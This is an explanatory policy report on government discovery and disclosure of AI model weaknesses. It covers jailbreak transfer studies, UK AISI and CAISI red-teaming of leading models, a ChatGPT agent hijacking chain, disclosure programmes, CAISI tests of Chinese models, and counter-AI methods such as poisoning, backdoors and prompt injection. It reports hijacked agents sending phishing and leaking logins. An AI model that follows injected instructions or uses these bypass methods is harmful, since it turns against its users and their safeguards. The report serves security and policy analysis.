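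Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested how much of this similarity comes from the training data. They started with 75 small language models, three trained separately on each of 25 datasets. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, producing 150 models. Then they tried each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on every model.

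The correlation in this table would be 1 if two models were vulnerable to exactly the same prompts. The last column takes the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model and compares how often they worked on the other.

| What the two models shared | Correlation | Success on the second model, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| The same original training run | 0.984 | 99% |
| The same data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 93% |
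| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 | 92% |

An agency with a large collection of jailbreaks for one of these models could therefore expect most of them to be useful against another. It could be less confident that its best method for one would also be the best for the other. The most effective of 91 types of attack stayed the most effective in only 27 percent of pairs of models from separate training runs on the same data, compared with 67 percent of pairs from the same run.

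The models were far smaller than the leading ones. They shared the same basic design and nearly all had the same safety training, so a Chinese and an American model may have less in common than any two of these. But the first row of the table applies directly to companies that build products on someone else's open-weight model. If an American company adapts a Chinese model, its product will probably inherit most of the original's weaknesses.

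Transfer can also fail completely. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading hosted models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

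This does not prove that the underlying models were immune, because the attacks also had to get past filters and other defences. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes how jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models also worked on leading systems. An agency that wants to know whether a rival's weakness endangers its own citizens has to test the models those citizens use, with their filters in place.

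### Are safeguards getting harder to defeat?

The best-defended hosted models have become much harder to jailbreak, mainly on the subjects their developers work hardest to protect. The UK AISI report compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first system, using a method that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. Even so, by the time of the report, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

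Defences against jailbreaks have improved unevenly. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's tests, Davies described a model that took about five hours to break on biological requests but only about 10 minutes on other harmful ones. The time needed to break recent models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributed the improvement to companies' spending on defences, since more capable models were not much harder to break. In a competition that UK AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, differences in capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

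In spring 2026, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged for the test, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version. This test and the earlier one covered different subjects, so the drop from seven hours to six does not show that defences got worse.

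Fable 5 did better. Anthropic reported that government and private testers, including UK AISI, had spent thousands of hours on its safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak. That total covers several teams, so it is not directly comparable with the hours one expert took to break an earlier model. The testing also did not rule out the narrower bypass that Amazon found, which the government learned of within three days of the release.

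FAR.AI estimated that an attacker using its automated toolkit could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain for $24, but would probably have to spend more than $14,000 on either of the two strongest models. A skilled attacker could do better, and on some models expertise increased the number of successful jailbreaks about tenfold. The estimates also depend on an automated grader. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), found that the grader missed 21 of the 85 Gemini responses that human reviewers had marked as positive, so Gemini may be cheaper to break than estimated.

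Automation makes hours of expert work a less reliable measure. In February 2026, UK AISI announced a technique that automatically finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Davies said attackers had developed more sophisticated methods every time defenders made progress. UK AISI does not appear to have published a second trends report, so no later official comparison shows whether the 40-fold improvement has continued.

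### How often do others find the same model weakness?

Nobody appears to have measured a rediscovery rate for jailbreaks, adversarial examples, prompt injections or backdoors. Chang and colleagues measured whether a known attack works on a second model, and UK AISI measured how long experts take to find any universal jailbreak, but neither result shows how likely others are to find a particular secret weakness.

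Researchers could adapt the methods of the RAND and Harvard studies of software flaws to AI models, but duplicates would be harder to define. Two people who report Heartbleed have found the same missing check, but it is less clear whether two attackers who beat KataGo with different rings have found the same weakness. Counting every ring attack as one weakness would produce a higher rediscovery rate than counting each kind of ring separately. It would make sense for an equities board to count two attacks as the same weakness if one repair would stop both. By that standard many of the ring attacks were different, since KataGo learned to resist one and still lost to the next.

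Some model weaknesses are easy to find. FAR.AI built some of its successful jailbreaks from techniques that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. One of the scale's four proposed criteria is "discoverability", or how easily someone could obtain the jailbreak, which would be scored by judgement rather than measured as a rate.

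Anthropic has also started a programme for outside researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. If it published how many reports described the same technique, the public would have a first estimate of how often different people find the same jailbreak. Like the Harvard figures, this estimate would leave out attackers who never report what they find.

### Which weaknesses behave like a zero-day?

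A specific jailbreak for a hosted model is much like a zero-day, and so is a gap in a filter. An agency can keep either one secret if few people know about it, and the provider can fix it soon after learning of it. A planted backdoor also resembles a zero-day while its trigger is secret, but it can be difficult to remove.

Some general weaknesses are lasting properties of AI models, at least as developers now build them. Users can jailbreak chatbots, image-recognition models tend to misread altered pictures, language models tend to follow instructions hidden in other people's text, and anyone can easily remove an open-weight model's refusals. Specialists already know about all of these, so a government has no secret to disclose.

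Like a zero-day, the ring attack was unpublished at first, but it still worked after it was disclosed and after several attempts to fix it. An agency deciding whether to disclose a similar weakness in a more important model could not assume that the developer could fix it. Disclosure would still warn users, who could stop relying on the model where it fails, but attackers would also learn about a weakness that might last for years.

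A method for generating attacks can be more valuable than any one attack. The method that produced the first ring attack later produced new ones against every defence that Tseng and colleagues tested, so an agency that kept such a method secret could make another attack if one was fixed. But developers need such methods too. Finding attacks took most of the computing in the nine rounds of training, and Tseng and colleagues thought that a way to find varied attacks that used less computing might eventually make a Go program fully robust. A government that kept such a method secret could be withholding what its own developers need to build better defences.

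## What happens when government testers find a flaw in a domestic developer's model?

In the cases made public so far, government testers told the developer about the flaw, and the developer tried to fix it. These cases may not be typical, since a flaw that testers kept secret would not appear in a company's blog post. The testers work under voluntary agreements, and no published rule appears to require them to report everything they find. Since June 2026 the NSA has also had a leading role in assessing American models, under a framework that is not public.

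### What access do the testers get?

The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart, now UK AISI, to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

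CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed, so it can measure what the models could do for someone who got past those safeguards.

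Companies choose whether to provide this access and whether to act on the results. NIST calls the changes they make "voluntary product improvements". Neither announcement covers who owns the findings, whether CAISI must pass all of them to the developer, or who can approve publication. When the two governments announced their work with OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2025, they left the details to the companies' blog posts.

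### ChatGPT agent

One of those posts, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), describes a case from discovery to repair. In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer and use websites on a user's behalf. The team used early access to learn how the system worked, then later attacked the released version.

It found two new security flaws. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. The team first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. But when it combined them with an agent hijacking attack, a form of prompt injection, the full attack succeeded about half the time. The team used ChatGPT agent itself to help find the flaws.

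CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. The VEP's deadlines allow more than four weeks to pass before a software maker hears about a flaw.

The repair was probably quick because OpenAI hosts the agent and could change it for everyone at once, and because the attack relied on conventional software flaws, which engineers can correct in the code. The attack needed several flaws in sequence, so fixing any one of them would have stopped it. OpenAI could therefore have blocked the attack without making the agent any better at resisting hijacking.

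### UK AISI's work on safeguards

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse for jailbreaks in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers its internal guidance on biological misuse, unreleased versions of the safeguards, and models without some of their usual restrictions. The testers could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check for harmful requests. OpenAI switched off some defences so that the testers could examine others separately, and it disabled the system that would have banned their accounts.

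OpenAI strengthened its safeguards each time the testers got past them, and the testers then tried again. They submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, which OpenAI could fix in the product. In response to others, OpenAI trained its classifiers further. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before they succeeded.

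The testers' inside access let them find weaknesses that outsiders would have struggled to discover. A government that kept such a weakness secret could argue more plausibly than it can for most software bugs that "nobody but us" would find it.

In the best-documented case of 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 but could not check the final repair. OpenAI had called the model's safeguards its strongest yet in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The jailbreak worked even when the model was acting as an agent over several exchanges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The security company Penligent reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, and expected more to turn up after OpenAI had blocked those.

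Telling the developer about a jailbreak is therefore only the first step. Someone also has to test the fix, which requires continued access to the model and the developer's cooperation.

### What did Executive Order 14409 change?

The executive order that created the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also gave the NSA a central part in testing American models. In it, President Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licences for new models.

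A developer can refuse to hand over a model but cannot stop the NSA from classifying it, according to a post by Christopher Koopman, the head of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

The order directs agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not define the phrase. Senator Ted Budd takes it to mean that the NSA's director decides when to share them, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). But the order's text clearly lets the director decide only which models to cover.

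Those assessments cover a model's abilities, such as finding flaws in other people's software, and the order does not mention weaknesses in the model itself. If NSA testers found a jailbreak during the 30 days, nothing in the order would require them to tell the developer. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, pointed out a similar gap for software: the order sets no route for telling defenders about the flaws that AI models find.

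The voluntary framework might cover this, but only participating companies can know. Officials completed it by early August 2026, and the White House did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The programme leaves out open-weight models. Later that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that Kosiba did not say whether any developer had provided an unreleased model.

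The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Budd asked the administration to let CAISI publish again, partly because its reports on Chinese models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe ones. CAISI can still tell developers about flaws privately during such a pause, but outsiders are less likely to learn whether it does.

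Congress could make the rules clearer. A Senate bill that Senator Warner's office (2026) published in July would provide for testing before release. Its definition of an AI weakness includes attacks that get around a model's safety mechanisms, so it would cover jailbreaks.

### Can a tester with ties to the NSA promise full disclosure?

CAISI can promise to report what its own staff find, but it cannot make that promise for evaluators from other agencies, who may join its tests. It also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings. An intelligence officer involved in a test could learn of a flaw as soon as CAISI did. Testing and intelligence work also overlap in Britain, where the NSA's counterparts have said they have access to Anthropic's Mythos through UK AISI, according to Axios' *Scoop*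 (2026).

Both bodies present themselves as helping developers. CAISI's task is to "actively protect the private sector from AI security risks", according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the institute aims to help governments understand AI's risks and to help leading developers make their systems more secure. Neither body promises in these statements to report every flaw to the developer, and the UK institute could share a finding with the British government without telling the developer.

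In the VEP, the NSA runs the secretariat and also wants to use some flaws. It has a similar double role with AI models. It helps design the tests, and its director decides which models to cover, but it also uses the models. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the NSA is trying out Mythos on the defences of US military networks and assessing how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Of the three agencies in charge of the classified tests, CISA has the clearest duty to defend civilian systems, but the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third.

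The NSA would gain more from keeping some weaknesses secret than others. It would have little use for a jailbreak of an American model if it could get a version without safeguards from the developer. A way to hijack an agent would be more useful. If a foreign official had used ChatGPT agent while logged in to an email account, CAISI's attack might have let a spy read the messages. But American users were exposed to the same attack, and OpenAI might have noticed it because the agent ran on its computers.

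Developers also have more power over CAISI than software makers have over the NSA. The NSA can study Windows without Microsoft's help, but CAISI needs companies to provide unreleased models and technical details. If a company learned that CAISI had concealed a flaw, the company could end its agreement, and others might do the same. The risk of losing access gives CAISI a strong reason to disclose flaws, though a company can respond only if it learns of the concealment.

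The government can also act on a flaw without explaining it. In June 2026, it restricted Claude Fable 5 after Amazon found a jailbreak. According to Anthropic, the government's letter contained no specific details of the national security concern, though the company understood it to be about a way past the model's safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic reported receiving no detailed written support for the government's position. A developer needs such details to reproduce a weakness and test a repair.

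### What can outside researchers do?

Researchers without such agreements often have nowhere to report a weakness. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products and found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36 percent). Only 48 companies (18 percent) mentioned AI weaknesses in their policies, and those companies welcomed some kinds of report much more than others.

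| Subject of the report | How often it was in scope |
|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 27% |
| Hallucination (making up false information) | 17% |

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any specific route for reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

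Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme, saying that fixing them takes long-term work by several kinds of specialist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. UK AISI's experience supports Google's view that fixes take time, but that is a poor reason to refuse reports, since OpenAI used UK AISI's reports to improve its safeguards.

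OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must first sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement, researchers need the company's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. Secrecy protects the public until the jailbreak is fixed, because criminals could use a published one, but after that it mainly protects the company's reputation. These agreements can also stop a researcher from warning a government, or another developer whose model has the same weakness.

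Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is more open. It does not pay, but anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference is due to pressure from the government's suspension of the model.

### Proposals for a common reporting system

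In 2024 Cattell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a fuller account of what each model is for and what is outside its scope. Researchers could then report behaviour that differs from this account, and an independent panel would settle disputes. This would help with jailbreaks, where researchers and developers often disagree about what counts as a flaw or how serious it is. At present the developer usually decides, and it has an interest in making its safeguards look strong.

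Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) addressed incompatible reporting forms in *FLARE-AI*. They compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. After consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, they built a free tool that lets a researcher fill in one form and send it to several developers, security bodies and incident databases. This is useful for weaknesses that transfer between models, though the tool cannot make a developer respond.

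Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to grade each jailbreak, coordinate repairs and publish totals. They base the idea on the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done similar work for software since 1988. The clearinghouse would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, so a company could not suppress a report. However, government agencies would receive working jailbreaks before anyone had fixed them.

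## What has the US government published about weaknesses in Chinese models?

CAISI has published at least six assessments of Chinese AI models since September 2025. The most detailed ones show how often several kinds of attack succeeded against the Chinese models and against American models, but CAISI has kept the attacks it developed itself private. CAISI told OpenAI when it found a way to hijack ChatGPT agent, but there is no public sign that it told the Chinese developers about its findings before publishing them.

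### The DeepSeek evaluation

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI began with DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Downloads of DeepSeek's open-weight models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) using 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

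CAISI tested for agent hijacking by putting agents to work in a simulated environment and trying to divert them with malicious instructions. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that, on one task, the attacks worked 37 percent of the time against DeepSeek and 4 percent of the time against the American models.

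When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. This may matter to users, but it is not a security weakness, because it happens without anyone attacking the model and the developer may have intended it.

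CAISI also found that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. To compare cost, CAISI used a cheaper American model, which performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35 percent less on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the cheaper model as GPT-5 mini.

### What changed in later evaluations

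| Published | Model | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Ability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, censorship |
| 12 December 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | Ability, censorship |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ability, cost |
| 17 July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Ability, hijacking, jailbreaks, refusals |
| 23 July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | Hacking ability, refusals |
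| 17 September 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Hacking ability |

NIST's list of releases includes no separate evaluation of Alibaba's Qwen models, though the list is incomplete. CAISI did use one Qwen model for comparison when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking for censorship in four languages. Kimi agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but 7 percent in English, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the censorship.

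In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. Its method comes from educational testing and treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and CAISI estimates both from the full set of results. The chance that a model solves a task is:

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task whose difficulty matches its ability. CAISI scores ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

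The new DeepSeek model did better on cost. It was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks.

The security results improved too. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers hid 31 public hijacking attacks in emails, calendar events and documents. For each model and task, they chose the attack that had worked best in preliminary trials, as a real attacker might, and measured it on new cases. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also ran an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the hosted American ones. That comparison covered only one malicious task and one route of attack.

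GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused to help build exploits in ten agentic tasks with no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

CAISI and Britain's testing body, UK AISI, evaluated Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps to complete. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

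### How fair were the comparisons?

For the security tests in its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the American models with their providers' usual filters, but it downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding filters. CAISI's reason is that companies that download a Chinese model get it in this form. The results are therefore more useful to those companies than to people using Z.ai's own hosted service, which CAISI did not test. CAISI acknowledged that results there might differ, especially for security. Ticong reported that CAISI also ran the DeepSeek models itself in 2025.

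CAISI measured ability using versions of the American models without their filters, as it often does. The American models were therefore at their most capable in these tests and at their most restricted in another set. The public cannot get the unrestricted hacking ability that CAISI measured, but the filters should make little difference in mathematics.

Every American model in the GLM-5.2 security tests was hosted, so the results cannot separate the effect of Chinese development from the effect of releasing a model without filters. An American open-weight model would be a better comparison, and CAISI included one, gpt-oss, in 2025.

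The testers compared Kimi K3 with an average for the best American models, which they did not name. On exploit development, Kimi scored 32.2 percent and the American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Outsiders who wanted to check the gap would have to guess which models to test.

CAISI uses private benchmarks as well as public ones because developers may have trained their models on public questions. On a public software engineering test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79 percent. On CAISI's private test, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and Opus scored 60 percent. DeepSeek's larger drop could mean that the company had prepared for the public test. But the American GPT-5.4 mini dropped by a similar amount, from 73 to 41 percent, so the private test may just be harder for less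 capable models.

CAISI took some care to be fair. It chose its benchmarks for the V4 evaluation before seeing the results and reproduced some of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it had set up the model correctly. For GLM-5.2, it used Z.ai's recommended prompt on mathematics tests, which raised scores by 5 to 10 percent.

CAISI has also published evidence of weaknesses in leading models generally. It helped analyse a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, so the difference between Chinese and American models is one of degree.

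### Security warning or advertisement?

The 2025 announcement was partly an advertisement for American AI. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The comparisons of price and general ability could help American companies win customers but had little to do with whether attackers could hijack an agent.

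Winsome Marketing argued on its company blog that the administration had built the conclusion into CAISI's instructions, but accepted that the security findings mattered if the methods were sound. The objection is partly right. The Action Plan specified which country's models CAISI should examine and which risks it should look for, and a test that counts only Communist Party narratives cannot detect a bias towards the American government. But the plan did not determine the scores. CAISI later reported findings that do not help American sellers, including that a DeepSeek model was usually cheaper than its American counterpart and that public attacks could not hijack GLM-5.2.

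CAISI's work is tied to the government's commercial aims. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its duties include helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. CAISI is now called CAISSI because President Trump ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The White House may also be tightening its control over the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move there.

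It is unclear whether DeepSeek or the Chinese government responded to the 2025 findings. Z.ai has taken its models' hacking ability seriously. In August 2026 it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### Scores, descriptions and working attacks

A government can disclose a weakness in a model at several levels of detail. It can publish a score, such as R1-0528's 94 percent, or describe the kind of attack, such as instructions hidden in a calendar event. It can also release the exact text of the attack, which the developer could use to train the model, though anyone else could use it to attack the model.

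CAISI published scores and descriptions. It had collected some of the working attacks online, so those were already public. It kept private its hijacking test and the system that generates attacks for each model. Like the method used against KataGo, that system could remain useful after any one attack is blocked.

The GLM-5.2 report does not mention a private warning to Z.ai. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, so even an immediate warning would have given Z.ai only nine days. CAISI appears to have treated OpenAI very differently, but the findings also differed. A general tendency to obey hidden instructions has no quick repair like the one OpenAI made to ChatGPT agent.

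### What was publication for?

Publication was most useful as a warning. A company choosing a model for an agent that reads customers' emails could learn from the 2025 results that DeepSeek was a risky choice, without needing to see the text of the attacks.

The reports were less suited to getting weaknesses fixed, because a developer can learn from a score that it has a problem but not which inputs cause it. They could still influence the next model. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so CAISI's July findings gave Z.ai some warning about GLM-5.3. Z.ai then delayed releasing the weights, but nobody has shown that CAISI's report was the reason.

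The extra two weeks do not seem to have solved the problem. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, and reported that the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 and check the bypass rates. CAISI had already found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own assessment in October, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

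Moonshot went further in October by releasing a Kimi model with deliberately limited ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). The company did not present this as a response to the American and British tests.

The United States has its own reasons to want such repairs, since criminals could use an easily jailbroken Chinese model to attack American companies. An intelligence agency might still want to keep a hijacking method secret, in case a Chinese ministry runs an AI agent on the model.

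### What the government could still be keeping secret

These reports show that the US government will publicise a rival's weaknesses in peacetime, at least when it loses little by doing so. CAISI could announce that DeepSeek's agents were easy to hijack without losing any ability to hijack them, because it had not released its tailored attacks and the copies people had already downloaded would stay vulnerable. A government can therefore warn the public about an open-weight model while keeping a working attack on it.

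The published results show very little about what the government has kept secret. NIST describes CAISI's national security testing as "unclassified evaluations", but CAISI also works with the intelligence agencies on methods and assessments. Its duties include looking for backdoors in adversaries' models, but the GLM-5.2 report contains no results on backdoors. A reader cannot tell whether CAISI did not look, found nothing or kept its findings secret.

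It is also unclear whether the Chinese government has published comparable tests of American models. Chinese testers would find it harder to copy CAISI's methods, because most leading American models can't be downloaded. They could download gpt-oss, but to test GPT-5.5 they would have to send their attacks to computers that OpenAI or its partners control. OpenAI might notice the attacks, fix the weakness or close the account. It would also be unlikely to switch off its filters for Chinese testers, though American companies do this for CAISI.

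## What could armed forces and spies do with flaws in a rival's AI?

Armed forces and spies could use flaws in a rival's AI to hide from it, corrupt what it learns, extract information from it, or turn an AI agent against its own user. These methods are part of counter-AI, which is military or intelligence activity meant to deceive, degrade or subvert an opponent's AI systems. The American and Chinese militaries both study these methods, but there is little public evidence that anyone has used a flaw in a trained model to gain an advantage in war. Most known deception on recent battlefields relies on decoys, false messages and jamming, which also work against an opponent who has no AI.

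### What each attack requires

A New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies found that military researchers in China fear American AI could help find and strike the country's nuclear missiles, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*. For example, one country might have trained a model to spot mobile missile launchers in satellite photographs, and a rival might want to protect its launchers.

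The rival could make the model misread the picture, for example by covering the launchers with a pattern that leads the model to classify them as fuel lorries. It can apply the pattern without access to the model, because it controls how its own launchers look, but designing a pattern that works is harder. The surest way is to test patterns on a copy of the model. Without a copy, the rival could train a similar model, find a pattern that fools it, and hope that the pattern also fools the original.

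An attacker could also "poison" the model by getting false examples into its training data before the country trains it. The attacker might break into the database, or park lorries with dummy missile tubes where satellites will photograph them and analysts will label them as launchers. The fewer genuine examples the country has, the more each false one affects the model. Poisoning is also one way to plant a backdoor.

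Spies may be more interested in what they can learn from a model. DARPA (2021), the Pentagon's research agency, listed extraction and inference among the threats that one of its software toolboxes covers. Extraction means copying a model by collecting its answers, and inference means deducing what was in its training data. Through inference, the rival might learn which of its own launchers the country has photographed. But this would take many queries, and outsiders can't query a military model on a closed network, so the rival would need a hacker or an insider.

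An attacker can turn an AI agent against its user with only a prompt injection in something the agent reads. If a country's analysts use an agent to collect reports about launchers from foreign websites, a rival could hide instructions on those sites. The defence contractor Booz Allen, which has a commercial interest in the idea, suggests using the same weakness against hackers who use AI agents. An agent that breaks into a network has to act on what it reads there, and the defender controls most of that material.

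An attacker can also disrupt an AI system without needing to know the model's weaknesses, by cutting its power supply, jamming its communications or tampering with the computer it runs on. These attacks may be just as effective as exploiting a flaw in the model.

### What has the United States tested?

DARPA announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in February 2019 to develop defences against broad categories of attack. Existing defences worked only against the specific attacks their designers had anticipated. DARPA's *GARD* lists the public results: a testbed for comparing defences, a toolbox of known attacks and defences, training materials, and a set of photographs called APRICOT. DARPA had passed some defensive tools to the Pentagon's AI office by March 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems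 from trickery* (2024). These tools help developers measure and improve a model's resistance, but none is a general defence against deception.

APRICOT tested attacks on image-recognition models outdoors, using more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. The patches were designed to make the models see objects that were not there. It was very hard to keep the attacks working as the light, distance and angle changed, though some patches still produced the intended mistake. Software could often flag the patches because they look so unlike anything else in an ordinary scene.

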